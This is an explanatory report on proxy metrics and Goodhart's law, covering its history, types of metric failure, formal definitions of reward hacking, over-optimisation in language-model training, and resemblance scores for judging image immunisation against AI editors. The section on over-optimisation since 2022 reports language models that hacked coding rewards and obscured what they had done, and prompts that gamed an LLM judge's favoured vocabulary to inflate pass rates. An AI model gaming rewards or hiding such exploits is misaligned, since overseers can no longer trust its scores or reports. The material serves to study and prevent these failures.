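# Proxy metrics that improve while the real goal is missed: image resemblance and password handling as examples

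## Proxy metrics and the goals they stand for

A proxy metric is a number that people use in place of a goal that is harder to measure. That goal is called the true objective. For someone who buys a step counter to stay healthy, health is the true objective and the daily step count is the proxy metric. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives other pairs, including test scores for education, gross domestic product for welfare and citation counts for good research.

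Neth separates several ways a proxy can differ from its goal. It may cover only some of the features that matter, as a step count does by leaving out sleep and diet. It may cover all of them but weight them wrongly, as a plain average of school marks does when some subjects matter more than others. Or it may measure something that usually accompanies the goal. A long queue usually accompanies good food, but a restaurant can also lengthen its queue by serving slowly. Proxies are still useful because, as Neth grants, they let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure.

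Some proxies are lower-is-better metrics, meaning that people read a fall as success. One example is the average waiting time at a doctor's surgery. The most common example in machine learning is the loss, a number that grows with the errors in a model's output and that training reduces.

Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for results that score well, whether through training, selection or repeated revision. A landlord who takes two hundred photographs of a flat and posts the most flattering one applies far more pressure than a landlord who takes and posts a single photograph, but the flat is no better for it. Machine learning routinely applies such pressure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, by definition makes a measure the target.

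Reward hacking is scoring well on a metric without achieving the true objective. For example, a child who earns pocket money for a clear bedroom floor can push everything under the bed. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers have since defined it formally. It does not imply bad intent. The child may know what the parents wanted, but a training procedure that contains no representation of the goal can produce the same kind of result.

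### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Discussions of these failures usually start from Goodhart's law, stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, but he did not write that sentence.

His own remark dates from 1975 and concerned money. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog that appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes how central banks in the early 1970s looked for an intermediate quantity that they could manage more directly than inflation. Each tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a boom and bust in property partly explained this, but the breakdowns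 seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. As an economist at the Bank of England, Goodhart had helped to estimate an apparently stable relationship for Britain in 1970, and it failed within a couple of years.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, Goodhart turned the observation into a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. His modesty is fair, because a bank that picks the measure with the best record is partly picking the luckiest one, and luck does not last. Luck could explain why the chosen measures fell back towards the others, but not why they ended up behaving worse. Goodhart's account gives no figures that would separate the effect of luck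 from the effect of pressure for control.

The same account describes two ways a target can do damage. First, people subject to the target change their behaviour to meet it. Here the law overlaps with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy changes the behaviour on which economists based their estimates. Second, the authorities that set the target also want to show that they have met it, so they may alter their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

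The general wording came two decades later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published the version that people now quote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on audit in British universities. Her references include Hoskin's chapter. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship, places the sentence on page 308, in a passage about examinations. Strathern argued there that the more everyone expects a student to get a good class of degree, the less an employer or tutor can learn from it about any one student. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also traces the law from Goodhart through Hoskin to Strathern, and adds that none of them stated it formally. Misattribution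 is still common. Neth, for example, gives Strathern's wording but cites Goodhart's 1975 paper.

The new wording also made a broader claim. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, stresses that Goodhart spoke of a statistical regularity, meaning a relationship between quantities, while the popular version covers any measure. Taken literally, the popular version is false. A thermostat measures and targets a room's temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Someone who wants to eliminate smallpox can safely count smallpox infections. On Davies's reading, Goodhart's law applies only to proxy metrics, which are targets that stand in for something else.

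Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, independently reached a similar conclusion. Campbell's law holds that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. Campbell's example of police work illustrates both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate the rate by leaving complaints unrecorded, or by recording them only after solving them. The pressure also distorted justice, because burglars caught in the act could earn lighter sentences by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, possibly including some they had not committed. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

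Whether Campbell or Goodhart came first is somewhat disputed. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, puts Campbell first, while Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say only that Campbell's law arguably has precedence. Campbell had written his paper by 1976, and versions of his idea go back to 1969, but the usual citations make him seem later than Goodhart because they date the paper to its journal printing in 1979.

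### Two numbers that should fall

Goodhart's and Campbell's examples come from institutions, but the same problem arises in much smaller technical settings. The main examples in this report are image resemblance and password handling.

Image immunisation adds a perturbation to a picture, a pattern of changes too slight for most viewers to notice, so that an AI editor cannot make unwanted edits to it. One way to judge the protection is a resemblance score, which compares the editor's output with a reference picture and should fall when the protection works.

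The other case is a login command, which a user types at a text prompt to sign in to a service. The command prints a warning if the user supplies the password in a way that could expose it to others. The number of warnings should fall when the user, or the developer of a script that runs the command, starts handling the password safely.

Both are lower-is-better metrics, and both record an absence: no resemblance in one case, no warnings in the other. An absence can have several causes. Suppose a householder puts a bucket under a leaking pipe and counts the drips. The count may drop to zero for any of these reasons:

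- a plumber has repaired the pipe
- the water now runs down behind the wall and misses the bucket
- someone has shut off the water to the whole house

The count is the same in all three cases, but only the repair achieves what the householder wanted. If the water is escaping by another route, the fault has moved to a place that the metric does not cover. If the supply is off, the bucket is dry because the system being measured has stopped working.

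The three possibilities in the bucket example also apply to the technical cases. A low resemblance score is equally consistent with an editor that could not make the unwanted edit, one that made it in a picture composed differently from the reference, and one that crashed and returned a blank image. Likewise, a warning may be missing because the password is now safe, because it is now exposed at a point that the command does not check, or because the command no longer logs anybody in.

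Metrics that should rise can mislead too, but they are a little harder to satisfy by accident. A mark of ninety in an exam requires correct answers from somewhere, even if the candidate copied them, whereas a count can be zero simply because nothing was recorded. Even Davies's smallpox example has this problem. Infections are the right thing to count, but a health ministry has only a count of reported infections, which also falls when clinics close or doctors stop sending in reports. Campbell described something similar in American crime statistics. On the evidence he cited, the main effect of a well-publicised federal crackdown on crime was that police under-recorded some offences and moved others into less serious categories.

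To tell the causes apart, the householder needs a second observation that does not involve the bucket. Opening a tap shows whether the supply is on, and a damp patch on the wall shows where the water went.

### Poor, degraded and tampered metrics

What happened to the system to cause a fall is a separate question from how the metric became misleading. A metric can become misleading in three quite different ways, and people often confuse them.

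A poor metric tracks the true objective badly even before anyone tries to improve the score. Easing the pressure to improve the score therefore does not help, and someone has to choose a better metric. Manheim treats specifying metrics that lie closer to the true goal as a problem in its own right.

A degraded metric tracked the objective until optimisation pressure broke the connection. Campbell's best examples are Soviet factories. Before planners turned them into targets, the total weight of a factory's products and the number of items it made were both useful summaries of its productivity. A nail factory did best by making its largest nails when the target was weight, and its smallest when the target was the number of items. Neth describes a milder version in which a university department maximises its publication count. At first research improves along with the count. Later the staff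 publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Such a metric can mislead people because the early evidence for it was sound, but a check made before the pressure began doesn't guarantee that the metric still tracks the objective afterwards.

A tampered metric no longer measures the system, because someone or something has interfered with the instrument or the record. In the household example, somebody empties the bucket before the count. Machine learning researchers call it wireheading when an agent manipulates its own reward signal, and Neth lists wireheading alongside reward hacking as a related worry. Under the broad definition given above, tampering is a form of reward hacking. The distinction still matters in practice because the remedy for tampering is to secure the measurement, and a better-designed metric doesn't protect against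 somebody who can rewrite the result.

Real cases are not always easy to classify. In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, schools paid contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, with the fee based on each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test. Nobody altered the test or the marks, so strictly speaking there was no tampering, but the scores no longer measured what the children had learned in general. The contractors replied, correctly as far as the contract went, that the agreed goal was a better score on that test. Campbell also passed on rumours of plain tampering in other programmes, where staff were said to have given the initial test in a way that kept scores low so that the later gain would look larger.

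Campbell and Davies also disagree about whether teaching to the test reflects a metric that was always poor or one that degraded. Campbell argues that achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lose that value when the score becomes the aim. Davies blames the test, and would rename the phenomenon "not testing for the outcomes you want". Campbell's diagnosis would support lowering the stakes, and Davies's would support improving the test. A school can find out whether scores reflected learning before the stakes went up, and if they did, Campbell's description is more accurate. But Davies is right that the weakness was there from the start, because any test leaves out part of what a school wants to teach. The omission does little harm until someone has a reason to teach only what is tested.

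## How optimisation separates a metric from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways that optimising a metric can separate it from its goal, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, which means keeping only the cases whose scores pass a threshold. A causal failure begins when someone intervenes in the system, and an adversarial failure involves a second party with its own aims. Several of these mechanisms often operate together.

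### Regressional failure

When a score contains random error, the highest scores tend to be those that the error raised. An employer who hires whoever gave the best interview selects partly for ability and partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as M = G + error, where M is the metric, G is the goal and the error follows a normal distribution (a bell curve).

With a few added assumptions, the model shows how much of a high score to believe. Suppose that G is also normal, that G and the error both average zero, and that they are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. The expected goal at a given score then follows in three steps:

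1. The variances of independent quantities add, so var(M) = var(G) + var(error). Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average.
2. The covariance of G and M, which measures how far they move together, equals var(G), because the independent error contributes nothing to it.
3. For normal quantities that average zero, the expected value of G at M = m is m multiplied by the covariance and divided by var(M).

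The result is:

E[G | M = m] = m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(error))

If the goal and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and a score of 3 predicts a goal value of 1.5. Symmetry gives the same answer, since two quantities with the same distribution that add up to 3 each have an expected value of 1.5. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, the same score predicts a goal value of only 0.75. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, so with equal variances a score of −3 predicts a goal value of −1.5.

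Selecting the best-scoring candidate from a larger pool widens the expected gap between score and goal value, but it also raises the expected goal value. If the goal and the error each have a variance of 1, the best-scoring of ten candidates has an average score of about 2.2 and an average goal value of about 1.1. For the best of a thousand, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3. An employer who took the scores at face value would overestimate the hire from the larger pool by more, but would still get a better employee on average.

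Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of failure as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone, says it seems the easiest form to beat: "just use Bayes!" In the model above, that means using the formula to scale down each score. The correction requires an estimate of how large the errors usually are, and it works only while the errors follow the assumed pattern.

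### Long-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never huge. Only about one in a billion is more than six standard deviations above the average. Many real errors have longer tails, meaning that extreme values are still rare but more common than in a normal distribution.

A small change to the model shows why this matters. Let the goal and the ordinary error each have a variance of 1 as before, but let one score in a hundred come from a faulty reading, whose error has a standard deviation of 10. A score of 4 is still probably an ordinary reading, and it predicts a goal value of about 1.9. A score of 6 has roughly a 90% chance of being a faulty reading, and it predicts only about 0.3. A score of 8 predicts less than 0.1. Someone who raised the threshold from 4 to 6 would therefore get a worse result by being more selective. (Strictly, this mixture only imitates a long tail over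 the range of scores used here.)

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, with long tails making harm more likely.

The tail of the goal's distribution matters too. If the goal and the error had the same distribution, the expected value of the goal would still be half the score, even at very high scores. High scores become misleading when huge errors are much more common than huge successes.

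In the faulty-reading example, the expected goal falls back towards the average but not below it, because the error is independent of the goal. For selection to give a worse result than no selection, something else must also be true, for example that the largest errors tend to occur with bad outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* formalises the problem without assuming independence.

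### Extremal failure

An extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a system into conditions where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. One cause is a model that is too simple. Suppose a farmer's gain from x units of fertiliser is 10x − x², but the farmer has tried no more than one unit and concluded that the gain is 10x. This rule is nearly right at one unit, where it predicts 10 and the gain is 9, but at ten units it predicts 100 and the gain is zero. The best amount is five units, with a gain of 25. Manheim and Garrabrant note that machine learning often produces this failure when a model omits terms that were small in the data.

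The other cause is a change of regime, where even a perfectly learned rule stops applying. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Its readings track wind damage well up to that speed but not beyond it, however carefully someone studied the normal range.

Scaling the scores down does not fix an extremal failure, because the error is systematic and the data contain little sign of it. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

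### Causal and adversarial failure

Two quantities can move together even when changing one would not change the other. A patient's recorded temperature usually falls as they recover, but a nurse could also lower it by cooling the patient's skin or writing down a smaller number, neither of which would make the patient healthier. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, cooling the skin is an intervention on an intermediary between goal and metric, while writing down a false number is metric manipulation.

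Optimisation can weaken the link between a metric and its goal by changing a cause they share. Two school tests may correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains every pupil in exam technique, pupils differ less in that skill, so each test predicts the other less well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from language models. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model that scores answers could learn to favour length. Selecting for its scores would then produce longer answers without improving them.

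A causal failure can occur even when people understand the starting conditions correctly. A planner may know exactly how windy a valley is and still find that building many windmills there slows the wind.

Adversarial failures involve someone who responds to the metric. In the best-known example, British authorities in colonial India reportedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the story with caution, but it shows how a reward can give people a reason to raise the count in a way the authorities had not considered.

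An adversary can also exploit a metric without anyone offering a reward. Suppose a recruiter ranks applicants by experience plus the number of keywords in their CVs. An agency that knows this can add keywords to the CVs of the clients it most wants to place. The recruiter's selection then favours those clients, although the ranking method hasn't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant link this case to Campbell's law. In their model, the agency's aim and the measure it selects on can be uncorrelated across all applicants and become correlated only among those the recruiter shortlists.

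### A worked example with three outputs

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Gans (2026) studies how people build preferences into AI systems and gives an example of reinforcement learning from human feedback that is small enough to check by hand. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then adjust a language model to earn a higher reward without moving too far from its starting behaviour.

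In the example, the language model can give only three outputs to a certain prompt, called good, fair and poor after their true quality. The reward model's score is based 60% on true quality and 40% on a spurious feature.

| Output | Starting share | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

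At the start, the reward looks like an excellent proxy. Its correlation with true quality, weighted by how often each output appears, is about 0.88. The poor output has the highest reward but appears only once in fifty answers on average, so an evaluator who sampled fifty would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it.

Training multiplies each output's share by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the shares to add up to one. λ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, so a smaller λ means more optimisation pressure. The loss is 1 minus the reward, so lower is better. Gans works out the starting point and the limit of extreme pressure, and the rows in between follow from the same formula.

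| Pressure | Share of poor output | Mean loss | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.448 | 0.743 |
| λ = 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.383 | 0.861 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.375 | 0.784 |
| λ = 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.366 | 0.555 |
| Extreme | 1.00 | 0.360 | 0.400 |

The loss falls in every row. True quality first improves, because mild pressure mostly replaces fair outputs with good ones. After that, the only way to lower the loss is to replace good outputs with poor ones, and quality collapses. Most of the fall in the loss, from 0.448 to 0.383, happens while quality is improving. The last small reduction, from 0.383 to 0.360, removes more than half of the true quality. A developer who watched only the loss would see it keep falling, but more slowly, as it usually does in successful training.

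### Defining reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave reward hacking a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). It compares policies, a policy being a rule by which a system chooses its actions. Write J for the average reward a policy can expect. A proxy is hackable if the set of available policies contains two, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

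A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

Unhackability is a demanding standard. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the main result of Skalse and colleagues as showing that, in any environment and for any true reward, nobody can create a non-trivial proxy that is guaranteed to be unhackable. "Non-trivial" excludes cases such as a proxy that gives every policy the same reward. But the definition concerns what is possible within a set of policies, and a particular training run may never reach the pair of policies for which the proxy rises while the true reward falls. In Gans's example, the proxy is hackable from the start, yet mild optimisation pressure only helps.

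A practical definition has to refer to what happens during optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proposes an operational sign of over-optimisation: the proxy score rises from one step to the next while performance on an independent assessment falls. In the table above, this sign first appears between λ = 0.04 and λ = 0.01.

Wahi does not offer this as a complete definition, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score without lowering quality. One of Wahi's examples shows the second case. In a production system where one language model judged another's work, new instructions that adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly raised the pass rate for the quality of the stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same, so the reported improvement was false, although quality had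 not fallen.

### Over-optimisation in language models since 2022

In 2022, Gao and colleagues studied the rise and fall of true quality seen in Gans's example. They optimised a language model against a reward model that had learned from a "gold standard" reward, so they could track the proxy and the standard separately. According to Karwowski and colleagues, performance on the standard followed a Goodhart curve, improving at first and then deteriorating. It deteriorated less when the reward model was larger or had more training data.

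Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to cover adversarial failure, because they judged the models of the time too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could do so. Neth cites 2025 research that strengthens this warning, in which language models hacked their rewards in coding and problem-solving and obscured what they had done. A curve fitted to the 2022 models therefore cannot safely be used to predict how much optimisation pressure a current system can withstand.

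Later research shows that the curve can take other shapes. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), whose analysis Wahi summarises, studied systems that generate several outputs and select one. Depending on the conditions, more selection could steadily improve true quality, improve it and then reduce it, reduce it from the start, or reduce it and then improve it.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimise a language model in three ways. They can change its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They can generate several outputs from the unchanged model and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. Or they can revise the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with every task. All three methods favour whatever the scorer overrates. If it overrates length, training can make the model wordier, selection can keep the wordiest output, and developers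 can add a request for more detail to the prompt.

Wahi compares the routes in a calculation with five possible outputs and two faulty proxies.

| Output | Starting share | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates a, the most common and worst output. Training the weights is represented by a procedure that can shift the shares freely, and prompting by a single parameter that shifts them in a fixed pattern, up to a limit. The results of best-of-n are calculated directly and exactly from the shares.

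With proxy A, the average true reward starts at 0.31. Training raises it to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Selection raises it to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the number of draws increases and output e is chosen more often. Ten draws have only about a 5% chance of including e, but a thousand draws almost always include it. With the prompt, the reward ends at 0.60 because the limits of the dial keep it from going lower.

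The protection disappears with proxy B. Training and selection now lower the true reward from the start, and on this prompt it ends at about 0.04 while the proxy reward ends at 0.87. The overrated output was already common, so even a method with a limited search could find it.

This is why Wahi declines to rank the three routes by safety. A method that moves further from the original behaviour does not necessarily do more damage, though limiting the movement has some value. Researchers often measure movement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Best-of-n cannot move the outputs by more than ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten draws. If the scorer's errors have a limited range, limiting the divergence also limits how much the average error can grow.

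A small movement in the wrong direction can be worse than a large one elsewhere. In another of Wahi's calculations, the proxy could overstate the truth by 0.33 with a set of options that moved the outputs by up to 0.28, but by 0.40 with a set that moved them by only 0.013. Limiting the length of edits to a prompt gives even less assurance, because one short instruction can change a model's behaviour considerably.

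Wahi's calculation involved no language model, and real prompts do not work like a single adjustable setting. The calculation can refute a universal ranking of the routes, but it does not show how often each one fails in practice. Real systems also combine the routes. A prompt may make an exploit more common, selection may then favour it, and developers may train the next model on the selected outputs, which makes the exploit permanent.

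### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Some imperfect proxies are safe to optimise. If a proxy overstates the quality of every output by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so the highest-scoring output is still the best one. Gans likewise proves that when the reward model agrees with true quality, reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot lower the value of the outputs, provided that the developers' aim is fixed and better quality is never worth less.

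Proxies that leave something out are harder cases. Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the value of the world depends on several features, the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force a trade-off. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value, because moving any resources it still used to a measured feature would raise the proxy.

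Neth points out that optimising an incomplete proxy may not be disastrous. Suppose true value is x + y, where x stands for happiness and y for beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the available resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A planner who measures only happiness ends with x at about 4.25 and no beauty at all. That total is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4. In the second case, optimising the crude proxy was better than doing nothing.

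Neth proposes two conditions that separate these outcomes:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Optimising the proxy fully then misses the best outcome, although it may still improve on the starting point.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy fully then leaves the world worse than it was.

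Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance. If neither condition holds, a proxy can be harmless even though it leaves out something of value. Suppose instead that true value is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to at most 5, and the proxy measures only y. Spending everything on y then maximises both the proxy and the true value.

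Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had relied on a different condition, called Compactness. Roughly, it requires that no one can keep trading one feature for another forever without either exceeding the available resources or falling below a given level of value. Neth objects that the condition guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and that it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get. Both objections are sound, and the example with 2 of each illustrates the first. But Neth's own conditions are hard to apply in practice, because checking whether Actual Balance holds requires already knowing how much the unmeasured features matter. The theorem also describes only the final state, not how soon the damage begins.

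Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such damage occurs in small simulated environments, including grids, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the other into it to create ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They then trained a policy on each proxy under increasing optimisation pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward at the greatest pressure was below its earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. This shows that decline is common but not inevitable, though the percentage depends on the environments and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems.

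### Stopping early

They explain the decline geometrically. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of possible behaviours, and the limits of the environment form the walls of that space. For example, a walker in a fenced field has the true objective of getting as far north as possible, but follows a proxy direction 60 degrees east of north. At first every step also gains ground to the north. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. Following it south-east still makes progress in the proxy direction, so the walker turns that way and loses ground to the north. If the proxy direction had been only 20 degrees east of north, the walker would have turned north-west and kept gaining ground to the north. Closer proxies are therefore safer. With further optimisation, the walker meets more fences, and may turn the wrong way at each one.

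The same picture gives a rule for when to stop optimising, provided there is a known upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimisation should stop once the gain in proxy reward, per unit of change in behaviour, falls below sin θ times the gain available in open ground. Beyond that point, further optimisation would lower at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy. For the walker who is 60 degrees off, the threshold is 0.87 and the gain along the fence is 0.26, so the walker should stop at the fence. At 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34 and the gain is 0.42, so the walker may continue.

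In the experiments, this rule prevented the decline in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. Because the rule is designed for the worst true reward possible at the angle θ, it often stops optimisation while the actual true reward is still improving. The loss tended to be smaller when θ was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

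The guarantee also depends on θ. If the real angle is larger than the assumed limit, in the worst case the policy does as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by evaluating the true reward directly, for example through expert judgement, even if that is costly.

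## Image protection judged by falling resemblance

Researchers usually judge image immunisation by how little the editor's output resembles a reference picture.

### How image immunisation works

An AI image editor takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "make her a witch", and returns a changed picture. Most editors in this research are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. The source picture and the instruction guide each step. The noise depends on a number called the seed, so the same picture and instruction can produce different results with different seeds.

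Immunisation happens before the owner publishes the picture. In its standard form it has five steps:

1. The protector sets a limit on how far any pixel value may change. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, allowed 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
2. The protector runs the editor on the unprotected picture and keeps the result as the reference edit.
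3. A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the editor's output, then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that takes the output further from the reference edit.
4. The program cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps, 100 times in Dong and colleagues' experiments, and adds the finished perturbation to the picture.

In symbols, if f(x, c) is the edit of picture x under instruction c, the program looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

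distance( f(x + δ, c), f(x, c) ), with no pixel value changed by more than ε.

The third step is slow if the program has to trace each pixel's effect through the whole editing process. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, timed two versions of PhotoGuard, an early immunisation method. Tracing the whole process took 311 seconds per picture, while disturbing only the editor's first internal encoding of it took about 8. Many methods therefore push apart quantities inside the editor, which is meant to push the outputs apart too, but the remaining editing steps can weaken the effect. These methods optimise a proxy for the distance between two outputs, which is itself a proxy for a failed edit.

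### PSNR, LPIPS and CLIP score

To evaluate a protection, researchers give the editor the protected and the unprotected picture with the same instruction and compare the two results. The oldest of the common scores begins with the mean squared error (MSE). For every pixel, one subtracts the value in one picture from the value in the other and squares the difference, and the MSE is the average of these squares. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts it to decibels:

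PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A larger error gives a lower PSNR, and a tenfold increase in the error lowers it by 10 dB.

Despite its name, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures how different two pictures look. A neural network already trained on other images processes both pictures, and LPIPS adds up the weighted differences between the network's internal responses at several layers. The score is zero for identical pictures and rises as they look less alike.

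Image protection counts as successful when PSNR falls and LPIPS rises, because both changes indicate less resemblance to the reference edit. Researchers also use both scores in the opposite direction, to check that the protected picture still looks like the original. Papers published in 2026, including *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, still judge protection by lost resemblance to the reference edit.

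A CLIP score doesn't require a reference edit. CLIP is a model that converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the edited picture and that of a text describing the requested result. If the edit of a protected picture doesn't match the description well, the score is low, which should mean that the protection worked.

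### One reference edit and many successful ones

An instruction rarely has only one correct result. Let S be the set of all usable pictures that fulfil the request, r the reference edit, and y the edit of the protected picture. Protection succeeds if y lies outside S, but PSNR and LPIPS measure only how far y is from r. Because r is in S, that distance is only an upper bound on the distance from y to the nearest member of S. An edit can be far from r and still lie in S, in which case the protection has failed.

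Dong and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction "make her a witch". The editor gave the woman in the unprotected picture heavy witch make-up. When the picture had either of two existing protections, the editor instead gave her features such as a pointed hat. The PSNR against the reference edit was 14.50 for one protection and 21.32 for the other, so the first had nearly five times the mean squared error. LPIPS was high for both. By these scores, both protections had an effect and the first had a much larger one, but the editor still turned the woman into a witch in both cases.

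A constructed example shows how little a PSNR of 14.5 need mean. Take the finished witch edit and add 48 to every pixel value, assuming that no value was above 207, so that none goes over the maximum of 255. Every difference is 48, so the mean squared error is 48² = 2,304, and

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(65,025 / 2,304) ≈ 14.5 dB.

The picture is paler, but the witch is fully visible, and anyone with a photo program can undo the change by subtracting 48 again.

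PSNR can also make a successful protection look poor. Suppose someone asks the editor to add a badge that covers 1% of the picture and differs by 100 levels from the cloth beneath it. The protection works perfectly, so the editor's output lacks the badge but otherwise matches the reference edit. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 100² = 100, and the PSNR is about 28.1 dB. Judged by PSNR, this complete success is far worse than the paler witch.

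Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, found such a reversal in real edits. The instruction was "Let the person wear a hat". One protection prevented the edit and had a PSNR of 16.44. Another failed to prevent it, and the person ended up in a green hat. Its PSNR was lower, and therefore better, at 11.60, because the hat in the reference edit was a different colour.

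Careful evaluators, including Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues, use the same seed for the protected and unprotected edits to keep differences between seeds out of the score. But the perturbation can itself push the editor towards another valid result, much as a new seed would. Gu and colleagues measured how much the edits changed when they added random perturbations under the same size limit as the protective ones. The average PSNR was 20.78 with Stable Diffusion 3 and 19.84 with InstructPix2Pix, the two editors they tested. A PSNR of about 21, as in one of the witch edits, may therefore reflect only the editor's sensitivity to noise.

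CLIP scores don't require a reference edit, but they can be misleading. Dong and colleagues show a case in which the unedited picture scored higher against a description of a person wearing a crown than a correctly edited picture with the crown. Wang and colleagues tested a variant that compares the change in the picture's embedding with the instruction. For "turn the hair pink", an edit that kept the person's face scored 0.091, while two that made the hair a stronger pink but altered the face scored 0.103 and 0.118.

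They also tried the simpler CLIP score on six protections. Five had a higher average than no protection, but the largest gap was only 0.012, while individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.03. It is more likely that the score could hardly detect protection than that the protections improved the edits.

### The Immunization Success Rate

Dong and colleagues replaced resemblance with a definition based on what an attacker wants, which is a clean picture that shows the requested change. Under their definition, protection succeeds if the edit meets at least one of two conditions:

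- **Semantic mismatch:** the output does not show what the instruction asked for.
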